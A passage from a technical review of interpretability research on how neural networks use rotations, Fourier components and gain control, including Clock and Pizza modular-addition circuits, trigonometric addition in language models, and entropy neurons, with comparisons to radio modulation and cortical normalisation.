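Such experiments require care in choosing what to remove. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) notes that the four models it studies pair each number in the first half of a vector with one in the second half. Deleting the second half would therefore break up every pair rather than remove the slow frequencies.

*How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) disputes the division into position and meaning. It argues that a slow pair still changes with distance, though more gradually, so a preference for low frequencies does not show that a model does not use position. It also cites evidence that changing the length of the training texts is enough to shift which frequencies a model uses. A pair that turns once in 10,000 tokens is nearly constant in a short message but separates the beginning of a long document from its end, so the role of a frequency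 depends partly on the texts.

Rotation rates also affect the difference that Momentum Attention adds. *Phase Space Attention* (2026) tested 240 combinations of rotation rate and γ, with three training runs each. Accuracy peaked at 60% with a rate of 0.03 radians per token, and the useful range ended at about 0.2. At a rate of 0.03, one token's rotation changes a vector by only 3% of its length. The models did best where rotation contributed almost nothing to the difference, which fits the simpler explanation that they needed the previous token's content. *Phase Space Attention* also concludes that the operator is not exploiting high-frequency content.

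Some recent designs also learn the rotation rates during training. *LeRoPE* (2026) adds one trainable number per frequency, 32 in all, and outperformed standard rotary encoding in every model tested, from 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters. *AdaRoPE* (2026) learns separate frequencies for each head, and performance dropped when all heads had to share one set. The frequencies tended to fall in early layers and rise in deeper ones, with most of the changes among the slowly rotating pairs.

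## Fourier components in networks that count and calculate

Small networks trained on arithmetic can learn to rotate vectors, whereas rotary encoding does so by design. The frequencies in these networks describe how an activation changes as a number in the question gets larger, rather than how it changes from one token to the next.

### Addition as rotation

Addition modulo p works like a clock face with p hours: when the total reaches p, it starts again from 0. Consider a wave that fits a whole number of cycles, k, into p steps. Its frequency is w = 2πk/p. We can place each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where its coordinates are cos(wa) and sin(wa). Adding b then turns the point by the angle wb, wherever it started, and adding p brings it back to the same place. In the notation used for filters,

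e^{iw(a+b)} = e^{iwb} · e^{iwa}

This property lets a wave pass through a time-invariant filter with its frequency unchanged. The correspondence with Fourier analysis is exact because the discrete Fourier transform assumes a series that wraps around at the ends, as numbers modulo p do.

The "Clock" method uses this property to add. Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, with k = 1, so that each step is 51.4°. The number 5 sits at 257.1° and has the coordinates (−0.223, −0.975). The number 4 sits at 205.7° and has the coordinates (−0.901, −0.434). A network that holds only the coordinates can still find the combined angle with two trigonometric identities:

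cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb) = 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb) = 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975

The point (−0.223, 0.975) lies at 102.9°, which is the position of 2. To read off the answer, the network gives each candidate c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which measures how well the candidate's direction lines up with the result. The scores for 0 to 6 are

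−0.22, 0.62, 1, 0.62, −0.22, −0.90, −0.90

so 2 wins. Its neighbours are not far behind, and with a larger modulus they get much closer. Modulo 113, a single slow wave gives them 0.998. More waves widen the gap. In the example, adding the scores for k = 2 gives the correct answer 2 and its neighbours 0.40, and adding those for k = 3 as well gives the correct answer 3 and every other candidate −0.5.

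### A transformer trained on addition modulo 113

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113. The network soon memorised these sums but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it learned to answer nearly all the remaining sums. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Nanda and colleagues argued from four kinds of evidence that the network had learned the Clock method.

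Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were noticeably present in the network's embeddings, the vectors that represent each number. Later parts of the network used five of them: k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, these five waves give the correct answer a total score of 5 and each of its neighbours about −2.

The second kind of evidence came from the weights that turn the neurons' activations into scores for the 113 answers. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, accounted for almost all of this matrix. What they left out was under 0.55% of its size. Reading the activations along the cosine direction for k = 14 gave

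44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb)

which is very nearly a multiple of the first identity above. Across the ten directions, the cosine or sine of the sum explained between 93% and 98% of the variance.

Nanda and colleagues then found that for 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple polynomial in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation. Replacing all 433 neurons' activations with these polynomials raised the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, by only 3%.

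Finally, they removed frequencies from the network's output. Removing any one of the five raised the loss considerably, while removing any of the others did not raise it. When they kept only the five, the loss fell by 70%. When they removed the ten directions from the neurons' activations, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer equal probability.

The first kind of evidence would be weak alone, since every list of numbers has a Fourier transform. The ablations are much stronger evidence because their results could easily have contradicted the Fourier description. Nanda and colleagues also measured, during training, how well the network would do with only the five frequencies. This measure began to improve well before accuracy on new sums did. The Clock method formed gradually, and the sudden improvement in accuracy came later, as training removed the memorised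 answers.

Similar structure appears in other small networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained an image generator to add numbers shown as pictures and found that it combines periodic features through trigonometric identities. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) found that a few Fourier components were necessary and sufficient for good performance in models trained on modular addition and subtraction in several artificial languages.

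### Clock and Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that very similar networks can add in a different way. Their "Pizza" method also places the numbers on a circle, but then averages the two points:

½(E_a + E_b) = cos(w(a−b)/2) · ( cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2) )

For 5 and 4 modulo 7, the average is (−0.562, −0.704), at an angle of 231.4°. Doubling this angle gives 462.9°, or 102.9° after subtracting a full turn, which is again the position of 2. The average for 1 + 1 lies in the opposite direction, at 51.4°, and doubling that also gives 102.9°. The averages of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so each answer corresponds to two opposite slices of the pizza.

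The method works less well for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because the average of their points falls near the centre. The sum 6 + 3 also equals 2 modulo 7, but the average of its two points is only 0.22 from the centre, compared with 0.90 for 5 + 4. The Pizza scores therefore contain a factor, |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, that is absent from the Clock scores. A Pizza network's predictions should be less confident when the two numbers are far apart on the circle.

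Zhong and colleagues looked for this difference in two networks trained on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other always attended equally to both numbers. They reduced the equal-attention network's embeddings to a single circle and compared its output scores with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula 75%, so a formula for the wrong method can still explain most of the variance.

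Zhong and colleagues also measured how the scores respond to small changes in each number's embedding. Averaging treats the two numbers alike, so a Pizza network should respond in the same way to both. The similarity between the responses was 99% in the equal-attention network and 33% in the ordinary one, which uses the Clock. As they varied the strength of attention and the width of the network, the learned method switched sharply between Clock and Pizza. Some networks used more complicated methods that fit neither description.

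The embeddings formed circles in both networks, so nobody could have told the two methods apart from the embeddings' spectrum alone.

### How ReLUs double an angle

Zhong and colleagues confirmed that the neurons double the angle by running the network on every possible input, but did not explain how. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, found the explanation in the new frequencies that a ReLU creates. When a cosine passes through a ReLU, the result begins

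ReLU(cos θ) = 1/π + ½ cos θ + (2/3π) cos 2θ + …

The third term has twice the original frequency, and the Pizza method depends on it.

Each neuron has a preferred angle φ and contributes to the output in the direction 2φ. Suppose eight neurons have preferred angles 45° apart, and the average of the two numbers is at an angle of 30°. Each neuron's activation is ReLU(cos(30° − φ)). Adding eight arrows with these lengths and directions 2φ gives (0.37, 0.71), which is at 63°, close to the correct 60°. Neurons with opposite preferred angles contribute in the same direction, so an average at 210° gives the same result as one at 30°.

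With more neurons the sum approaches an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c))

with φ running over a full turn. The constant and the original frequency cancel out, and the doubled frequency survives. Yip and colleagues therefore describe the layer as performing numerical integration: each neuron supplies one narrow rectangle, and the rectangles together approximate the area under a curve. For one frequency in their main model, the neurons' preferred angles were about 3° apart on average, and the output angles were almost exactly double the input angles. They found the same pattern in another 150 transformers.

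The integral also allowed Yip and colleagues to prove an upper bound on the layer's error. The curve can rise or fall only so steeply, which limits the error in each rectangle, so they could calculate the bound from the weights without running all 3,481 inputs. They required the bound to be smaller than the quantity that the layer computes. This is a modest standard for a network that adds almost perfectly, but an incorrect description of the mechanism would be unlikely to meet it.

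Yip and colleagues' account also explains why Pizza networks can handle numbers on opposite sides of the circle. For these numbers, w(a−b) is 180°, so the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| is 0. But the networks also have a weaker second wave at twice each main frequency, and the corresponding factor for that wave is 1. Zhong and colleagues had noticed these second waves but thought they played little part in the final predictions. According to Yip and colleagues, they compensate where the main factor is 0, which is why the overall scores of a Pizza network can look more like those of a Clock.

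### Other groups and other orders

Addition modulo p is an example of a group, a set with an operation that combines any two elements and can be undone. Permutations, the ways of rearranging several objects, form another group. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the Clock account to such cases using representations, which assign a matrix to each element so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. For addition modulo p, the matrices are rotations, and the Clock is a special case. For permutations of three objects, they can be the rotations and reflections of a triangle.

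A network that can be described by a representation can sometimes be described in other ways too. For example, permutations are even or odd, depending on whether an even or odd number of swaps produces them, and combining two even or two odd ones gives an even one. A network could keep track of this by multiplying 1s and −1s, which is a very simple representation. One could equally say that it records which half of the group each permutation belongs to. These halves are called cosets, and other researchers have described similar networks in terms of them. A spectrum that shows only the 1s and −1s isn't enough to decide which description is better.

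*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews how much earlier results differed, even on modular addition. Simple networks without attention learned about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, transformers learned far fewer, and different training settings led to different circuits. The paper argues that a single, more abstract algorithm underlies these solutions. This may be right, but a description that covers more networks predicts less about each one.

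A spectrum can also mislead if the researcher lists the inputs in an unhelpful order. Networks trained to multiply modulo p seemed to use nearly all frequencies, which researchers took as a sign of a messier method. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) used a different measure of progress for multiplication because the number of dominant frequencies was less informative than it was for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the dense spectrum came from the order in which the analysis listed the inputs.

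The reason is easy to see modulo 7, where the successive powers of 3 are

1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5

The first six powers of 3 modulo 7 include every number from 1 to 6 once, so we can replace each number with its exponent. For example, 5 is 3⁵ and 4 is 3⁴. To multiply them, we add the exponents and get 9, which is 3 modulo 6. The answer is therefore 3³, which is 6 modulo 7, and this matches 5 × 4 = 20 = 2 × 7 + 6. Multiplying numbers modulo 7 is thus the same as adding their exponents modulo 6. A wave that is smooth when the numbers are ordered by exponent looks jagged in the usual order and needs many frequencies to describe. When *The Discrete-Log Clock* used a Fourier transform over the exponents, the embeddings had only a few strong components and the neurons fell into clear groups by frequency.

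### Periodic numbers in language models

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found periodic patterns in a language model doing ordinary addition, which has no obvious need for them because it doesn't wrap around. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, which was already trained on general text, to add numbers up to 260, and it reached 99.74% accuracy. They then took the scores that each layer contributed to the possible answers and applied a Fourier transform across those answers. The strongest short periods were about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

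The slow waves favour answers of roughly the right size, and the fast ones pick out the right answer among them. For the sum 15 + 93, a wave with a period of 2 favours every even number, and one with a period of 10 favours every number ending in 8. To test this, Zhou and colleagues removed either the slow waves (periods longer than about 10) or the fast ones from the outputs of the attention layers, the feed-forward layers or both.

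| Waves removed | Attention layers only | Feed-forward layers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The figures are the model's remaining accuracy. The feed-forward layers mainly supply the approximate size of the answer, and the attention layers contribute more to its exact value. The mistakes also fit this account. Without slow waves in the feed-forward layers, answers were wrong by 10, 50 or 100 but usually had the correct last digit. Without fast waves in the attention layers, answers were wrong by less than 6.

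The same model trained on addition from scratch showed no such waves and reached only 94.4%. A smaller model, GPT-2-small, reached 54% from scratch but 100% when Zhou and colleagues gave it number embeddings from a model already trained on text. The embeddings help, though they contain more than waves. Zhou and colleagues also point out that every wrong answer from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in their tests was off by a multiple of 10. This is weak evidence for Fourier features, because someone who adds column by column and forgets to carry a 1 is also off by a multiple of 10.

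Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models of six to eight billion parameters without training them further. They describe a number's activation as a generalised helix, made of a straight line plus circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, which together need nine coordinates.

Researchers tested the helix with activation patching. They gave the model GPT-J a sum, such as a′ + b, and replaced its activation for a′ with an activation for a different number, a. At the best layer, inserting the complete activation raised the score of the new correct answer, a + b, by 8.34 on average, and inserting only the helix raised it by 7.21. Using the nine directions in which the activations vary most raised it by 6.13, and using a polynomial with nine terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect. For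 multiplication by 1.5, however, the helix did worse than the directions of greatest variation, so it probably doesn't fully describe how the model represents numbers.

Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the Clock method. In GPT-J, they traced how attention heads bring the helices of a and b to the last token, how feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the helix of a + b, and how later layers turn it into an answer. They acknowledge that they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, which is the step that distinguishes the Clock from the Pizza. Their evidence for a periodic representation of the inputs and the answer is good, but their evidence for the Clock method is much weaker.

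### Waves or heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had examined two of the same models, along with two versions of Llama 3, and concluded instead that the models have no single method for arithmetic and rely on a "bag of heuristics". One neuron in Llama3-8B responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of those results. Others respond when the first number is even or when the answer leaves a certain remainder after division. Each neuron raises the right answer's score a little, and their combined effect is usually enough to give it the highest score.

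Nikankin and colleagues used an automatic procedure to sort 91% of the most important neurons into types according to the heuristic they implement. Switching off all the neurons of one type reduced accuracy on the sums to which its heuristic applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. It had a smaller effect on other sums. The researchers accept the evidence for Fourier features but consider these features only part of the mechanism.

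The bag-of-heuristics and Fourier accounts overlap. A neuron that responds to even sums is a heuristic, and its activation is also a wave with a period of 2. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 has a single bump in its activation, which a few slow waves can approximate. The accounts disagree mainly about how the neurons are organised. In a bag of heuristics, the neurons contribute independently, whereas a Fourier method needs groups of neurons with the same period whose contributions add up to the correct angle.

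In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found such groups in Llama-3.1-8B. Layer 18's contribution to addition comes mostly from 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer. Switching them off reduced accuracy from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For 18 + 4, each group's arrows add up to one that points to the position of 22 on that group's circle.

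Two of the neurons deal with odd and even sums. Without them, the model shifted some of its probability from the correct answer to neighbouring numbers, as expected after removing a wave with a period of 2. At least in this layer, this behaviour is close to the organised method that the Fourier account predicts. The individual neurons still look like heuristics, and many of them apply a different set of weights to each of the two numbers, then multiply the results.

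### Patterns that are present but not used

Feucht and colleagues studied questions such as "what month is six months after August?". Llama-3.1-8B answers this with ordinary addition. It treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February. Like other language models, it also represents the months on a circle, but it does not find the answer by moving six steps around it.

To show this, Feucht and colleagues took the activations that the month question produced in layer 18 and inserted them into an ordinary sum. The model answered 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month. Conversely, inserting the activations from 6 + 8 into a month question made the model answer February. A circle of months did not appear at the last token until layers 22 to 25, after the model had done the addition. When the model got a month question wrong, inserting its activations into a sum still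 produced the correct total 63% of the time, so many of its errors occurred in the conversion back to a month.

They also changed the model's answers by rotating its activations on the circles for addition. This worked reliably only when they made the circles ten times larger than normal, which suggests that these waves alone don't control the answer.

A periodic pattern can also come from the training text, without any calculation. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model and set of word embeddings they examined. The same peaks appeared in counts of how often each number from 0 to 999 occurs in a large body of text. A model that learned only how common each number is could therefore have a spectrum with these peaks.

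Fu and colleagues asked when the peaks come with something more useful, embeddings from which a linear probe can tell a number's remainder. They proved that a peak is necessary for this but not sufficient. A small example based on their proof shows why. Suppose each number from 0 to 7 has a one-number embedding, in one of two versions:

0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1

0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4

In both lists, the embeddings of odd numbers are higher than those of even numbers by 1 on average, so the component with a period of 2 is equally strong. In the first list, any threshold between 0 and 1 separates odd from even. In the second, no threshold works because 1 and 2 have the same embedding.

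Trained networks showed the same difference. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same 10 billion tokens. Probes for the last digit scored 85 on the transformer's embeddings, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Probes on the LSTM's embeddings did no better than guessing, although the LSTM had a stronger peak at a period of 10. When the researchers replaced every number in the transformer's training text with one drawn at random according to how common each number was, the peaks remained but the probes dropped to chance.

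Fu and Zhou both worked on the 2024 study of GPT-2-XL, and their new paper lists it and the study by Nanda and colleagues among those that inferred too much from spectra. The criticism is fair for the evidence from embeddings, but both earlier studies also removed frequencies and measured how much worse the models performed. That is better evidence than a spectral peak or a successful probe. A probe shows that information is available, but the example of the months shows that a model may not use it.

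Fu and colleagues also trained models only on addition, and found that the periods depend on the base of the number system. Models trained on six-digit sums in base 10 learned remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10, while those trained in base 15 learned remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, which is not a product of smaller coprime numbers, the peaks appeared at arbitrary frequencies and the probes failed.

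### Ringing in a model that counts characters

Ringing is the engineering term for the ripples that appear around a sharp peak or edge when a filter removes the high frequencies needed to form it. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for a pattern in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a text has lines of limited width, the model can predict where each line will break. To do so, it must track how many characters the current line contains, although it receives only tokens.

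Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each value of this count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie along a twisting curve rather than a straight line, even though a linear probe can predict the count very accurately. Six dimensions captured 95% of the curve's variation. The researchers also trained a separate probe for each count. Each probe responds most strongly at its own count. Its response falls as the count moves away, then rises again further out, producing faint extra bands on either side.

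The extra bands follow from fitting many distinct counts into a few dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with 150 points on a circle. Ideally, each point's vector would be similar to its neighbours' and perpendicular to all the rest, which is easy in 150 dimensions. They then keep only the five dimensions that best preserve these similarities. The desired similarity depends only on the distance between two points, so the table of similarities acts as a shift-invariant filter, and its eigenvectors are waves. The best five are a constant, a cosine and sine with one cycle around the circle, and a cosine and sine with two.

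If these five have equal weight, the similarity between two points separated by an angle θ is

(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5

This equals 1 when the points coincide and falls to 0 at 72°. It reaches −0.25 at about 104°, returns to 0 at 144° and rises to 0.2 on the far side of the circle. Discarding dimensions removes the faster waves that would have cancelled these ripples, just as an ideal low-pass filter would, so the engineering term is exact for the circle.

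The Fourier description is only approximate for the real model. Character counts do not wrap around, and the probes respond to wider ranges as the count increases, so similarity depends on more than the distance between two counts. Pure waves are therefore not the natural components. Gurnee and colleagues still found the same ripples in the model's average activations, its probes and its individual features. They also describe ringing as interference between features that must share a few dimensions.

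They altered the six-dimensional curve to test whether the model uses it. Removing these dimensions from an early layer had a large effect only where the next token should have been a line break. In a prompt whose last line contained 42 characters, replacing the position on the curve with the positions for other counts changed whether the model started a new line. These experiments show that the model uses the curve, but the ripples may just be a side effect of saving space.

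The model also has to compare the count with the line width, which it represents on a second curve. Certain attention heads rotate one curve so that it lines up with the other at a fixed offset, and they respond most strongly when the line has a particular number of characters left. As in the Clock method, a rotation takes the place of adding a constant. But these curves do not close into circles, so one rotation cannot represent the same offset exactly at every count. The model combines several heads with different offsets to estimate the remaining space.

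## Modulation and gain control

The Clock method adds numbers by multiplying waves. Radio engineers also multiply waves to transmit speech and music, and call this modulation. Interpretability researchers use the word much more loosely, for almost any case where one part of a network changes what another part does.

### Carriers and messages

A radio transmitter imposes a slowly varying message x(t) on a much faster wave, the carrier. In amplitude modulation (AM), the message varies the size of the carrier:

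s(t) = [1 + m·x(t)] · cos(ω_c t)

In phase modulation (PM), it varies the carrier's timing:

s(t) = cos(ω_c t + m·x(t))

Here ω_c is the carrier frequency, and m sets how strongly the message affects the carrier. Frequency modulation (FM) is closely related to PM, but in FM the message controls how fast the phase changes.

To recover the message from an AM signal, a receiver can multiply the signal by the carrier again:

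s(t) · cos(ω_c t) = ½[1 + m·x(t)] + ½[1 + m·x(t)] · cos(2ω_c t)

The first term contains the message, and a low-pass filter removes the second, which oscillates at about twice the carrier frequency. For a PM signal, multiplying by −sin(ω_c t) and filtering leaves ½ sin(m·x(t)), which is nearly proportional to the message when m is small.

A short series shows why the receiver needs the right carrier. Multiplying the message 3, 3, 5, 5 by the carrier 1, −1, 1, −1 gives

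3, −3, 5, −5

Multiplying the modulated signal by the same carrier again restores the original values, 3, 3, 5, 5. Multiplying it instead by a slower carrier, 1, 1, −1, −1, gives 3, −3, −5, 5, which averages to zero. Many radio stations can therefore broadcast at once if each uses a different carrier.

Modulation in the strict sense involves a carrier, a message and a way to separate them again. The loose sense requires none of these. For example, *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for neurons that affect how often a language model repeats a statement from its prompt, and describes no carrier wave.

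### Adding or multiplying

Even in the loose sense, "A modulates B" should mean more than "A and B both affect the output". A reasonable requirement is that A changes the size of B's effect, which an experimenter can test by varying the two inputs separately and then together.

Suppose a unit's response is 2 when both inputs are low, 4 when only the first is high and 5 when only the second is high. If the effects add, the response with both high should be 4 + 5 − 2 = 7. If they multiply, the first input doubles the response and the second multiplies it by 2.5, so the response should be 2 × 2 × 2.5 = 10. A result of 7 means that both inputs affect the response but neither modulates the other.

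The result depends on the scale of measurement. The logarithms of 2, 4, 5 and 10 follow the additive rule exactly. In language models, the softmax exponentiates scores, so two components that add to a token's score multiply its odds. An experimenter therefore has to choose between scores and probabilities before running the test.

The four outputs from two binary inputs also aren't enough to distinguish multiplication from a threshold. If a and b can each be 0 or 1, then a·b and ReLU(a + b − 1) are both 1 when a = b = 1 and 0 otherwise. They differ only at other values, such as a = b = 2, where a·b is 4 and ReLU(a + b − 1) is 3.

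### Gain control in the cortex

In automatic gain control, a circuit sets its own gain according to the strength of the signal. Radios use it to keep a nearby station from sounding much louder than a distant one. Neuroscientists have good evidence for something similar in the brain.

David Heeger developed the normalisation model in the early 1990s to explain responses in the primary visual cortex. In a simple form, the response of neuron i is

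R_i = D_i / (σ + Σ_k D_k)

where D_i is the drive from the neuron's own receptive field, the sum runs over a pool of neighbouring neurons, and σ is a constant. With σ = 1 and two neurons whose drives are 3 and 1, the responses are 0.6 and 0.2. If the contrast of the image rises tenfold, the drives become 30 and 10, but the responses rise only to 0.73 and 0.24. The neurons stay within their working range, and the ratio between them remains 3 to 1.

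In a 2012 review, Matteo Carandini and Heeger proposed that many neural systems perform this computation. *Hierarchical Neural Circuit Theory of Normalization and Inter-areal Communication* lists applications to smell, hearing, touch, attention, working memory and decision-making. It also points out that different mechanisms could carry out the computation the formula describes. A good fit to the formula therefore doesn't show which mechanism a circuit uses.

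*Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex* fitted a version of the normalisation model to the responses of macaque neurons to natural images. This version predicted the responses better than linear-nonlinear and wavelet models did and came closer to the accuracy of convolutional networks. In a rival model, a neuron's response to two objects is a weighted average of its responses to each alone. But in some regions of monkey cortex, many neurons respond to a pair as they would to one of the objects, which averaging can't explain. The normalisation model predicts this behaviour, as *The normalization model predicts responses in the human visual cortex* recounts.

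Gain control in the brain is usually incomplete. *Adaptation in auditory processing* reports that in ferret auditory cortex, gain rises when the contrast of a sound falls, but not enough to cancel the change. The same equations describe gain changes in visual and auditory cortex.

### Normalisation layers

Transformers contain gain control by design. Before each layer reads the residual stream, and again before the final output, a normalisation layer rescales the vector x. The common version called LayerNorm computes

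LN(x) = γ · (x − mean) / √(variance + ε) + β

where the mean and variance are those of the vector's own entries, training sets γ and β, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The vector 6, 2, −2, −6 becomes 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 before γ and β act, and so does a vector twice as large. Because ε is so small, the compensation is nearly complete, unlike in the cortex. The layer also calculates its gain afresh for every token, whereas a radio adjusts its gain over time.

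A language model may hardly need this adjustment after training. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced the variable divisor with a constant in all four sizes of GPT-2, converting the normalisation layers step by step during a little further training. On a filtered set of texts, the loss was only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than in the best model that kept its normalisation.

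However, ignoring gain control can mislead researchers. A common way to estimate an attention head's direct effect on the output treats the final gain as fixed. Baroni and colleagues found that these estimates were off by an average of 49% of the true effect's size in GPT-2 Small, but had no error in the version without normalisation. Changes in gain can also make a network seem to repair itself after an ablation.

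### Entropy neurons

Some neurons in language models appear to work mainly by changing this final gain. A model multiplies the last residual-stream vector by the unembedding matrix to get one score per token, and the softmax converts these scores into probabilities. The entropy of the probabilities is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when the probability is spread over many tokens.

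Researchers noticed that a few neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 had large output weights but almost no direct effect on the scores. Katz and Belinkov suggested that these neurons add a constant bias to the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues found that increasing the neurons' activations changed the entropy of the model's output, and named them entropy neurons. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues then worked out the mechanism in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024).

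The unembedding matrix of GPT-2 Small converts 768 numbers into 50,257 token scores. About a dozen directions in the residual stream have almost no direct effect on these scores, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively to those directions. Their output lengthens the residual stream vector without favouring any token. The final LayerNorm then divides the whole vector by a larger number, which shrinks all the scores.

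As a simplified example, let the part of the vector that affects the scores have length 3, and let three tokens have scores of 5, 2.5 and 0. An entropy neuron adds a perpendicular part of length 4. The total length is now 5, so normalisation multiplies the scores by 3/5:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Probability before | 91.8% | 7.5% | 0.6% |
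| Score after | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Probability after | 78.6% | 17.5% | 3.9% |

The order of the tokens is unchanged, but the model is less confident. The first token's lead over the third falls from 5 to 3, and its lead over the second falls from 2.5 to 1.5. Both leads shrink to 60% of their original size, so the change is multiplicative by the test above. Subtraction would have reduced both leads by the same amount.

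Stolfo and colleagues tested the mechanism by fixing each neuron's activation at its average and measuring the change in loss. They then repeated the ablation with the LayerNorm divisor held at its original value, which should remove most of a neuron's effect if it acts through the gain. Freezing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, but it made a substantial difference for the six entropy neurons, some of which kept only a small fraction of their effect.

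The share of the effect that passed through the final normalisation reached about 80% in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma. Gain control therefore explains most of the effect in the first three models but only part of it in the other two. One possible reason for the difference is dropout, which randomly switches off activations during training. A version of Pythia trained with dropout had a more pronounced set of ignored directions than one trained without it.

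One of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small slightly increases the loss when the model's prediction is right and prevents large losses when the model is confidently wrong. Its effect is especially clear in repeated text, where the model becomes very confident because it can copy what came before. When Stolfo and colleagues repeated a 100-token passage and capped the neuron's activation during the repeat at its earlier average, the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%. Disabling three of the attention heads that detect repetition brought the neuron's activation close to its level before the repeat, so these heads help set the gain.

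The same study found other neurons that regulate confidence by addition. These "token frequency neurons" raise or lower each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency, regardless of its current score. The phrase "modulates confidence" describes both kinds of neuron without distinguishing them.

Later work confirmed the mechanism but suggested it matters less than first thought. Baroni and colleagues found that ablating the three strongest entropy neurons no longer affected the loss in a version of GPT-2 Medium without normalisation, as the gain account predicts. But the effect was also weaker in a control model that had the same extra training and kept its normalisation, so removing normalisation explains only part of the change. Removing normalisation also made the model overconfident, and its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53. The researchers think this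 drop is too large to be explained by disabled entropy neurons alone.

Entropy neurons also don't seem to explain why chat models differ in confidence from their base models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons before and after post-training, with very similar weights, and concluded that they can't account for the difference. That conclusion is a little hasty, because a neuron with unchanged output weights can still become more or less active if earlier layers change.

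Tighidet and colleagues examined whether entropy neurons suppress copying from the context. They gave models prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of", where the context contradicts what the model learned in training. They fixed 12 entropy neurons in Phi-1.5 at their average activations. Among answers that had matched neither the context nor the model's learned knowledge, 2.5% switched to match the context, compared with 0.3% for random sets of neurons. Among answers that had matched the learned knowledge, only 0.4% switched. The largest shift towards the context that they highlight was 6.2%, in Llama-3-8B.

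These switches are also hard to attribute to gain. The models always chose the highest-scoring token, and multiplying all the scores by the same positive factor can't change which token scores highest. The neurons' small direct effects on the scores are a more likely cause, along with the fixed offset β in models that have one. In Llama-3-8B, the neurons selected as entropy neurons lacked the large output weights that first drew attention to entropy neurons in GPT-2.

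### Amplitude and phase in the auditory cortex

None of these neurons uses a carrier. The human auditory cortex is a better example of modulation in the strict sense, because experiments there can test the formulas' predictions.

If the message is a regular wave of frequency ω_m, the AM formula expands to

cos(ω_c t) + (m/2) cos((ω_c + ω_m)t) + (m/2) cos((ω_c − ω_m)t)

The two extra frequencies, one on each side of the carrier, are called sidebands. Adding a carrier and a message together would produce only the two original frequencies, so sidebands are the wave version of the interaction test. PM with a small m gives almost the same three frequencies, but it shifts both sidebands by a quarter of a cycle. We can therefore tell the two kinds apart by comparing phases:

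α = (θ_upper − θ_carrier) − (θ_carrier − θ_lower)

For AM, α is 0, and for PM it is π, or half a cycle.

In *Concurrent Encoding of Frequency and Amplitude Modulation in Human Auditory Cortex* (2006), Luo, Wang and colleagues used this to study how the brain represents a sound whose loudness and pitch change at the same time. Twelve people listened to tones whose loudness varied 37 times a second and whose pitch swept up and down between 220 and 880 Hz, at one of nine rates from 0.3 to 8 Hz. The researchers recorded the listeners' brain magnetic fields with magnetoencephalography (MEG).

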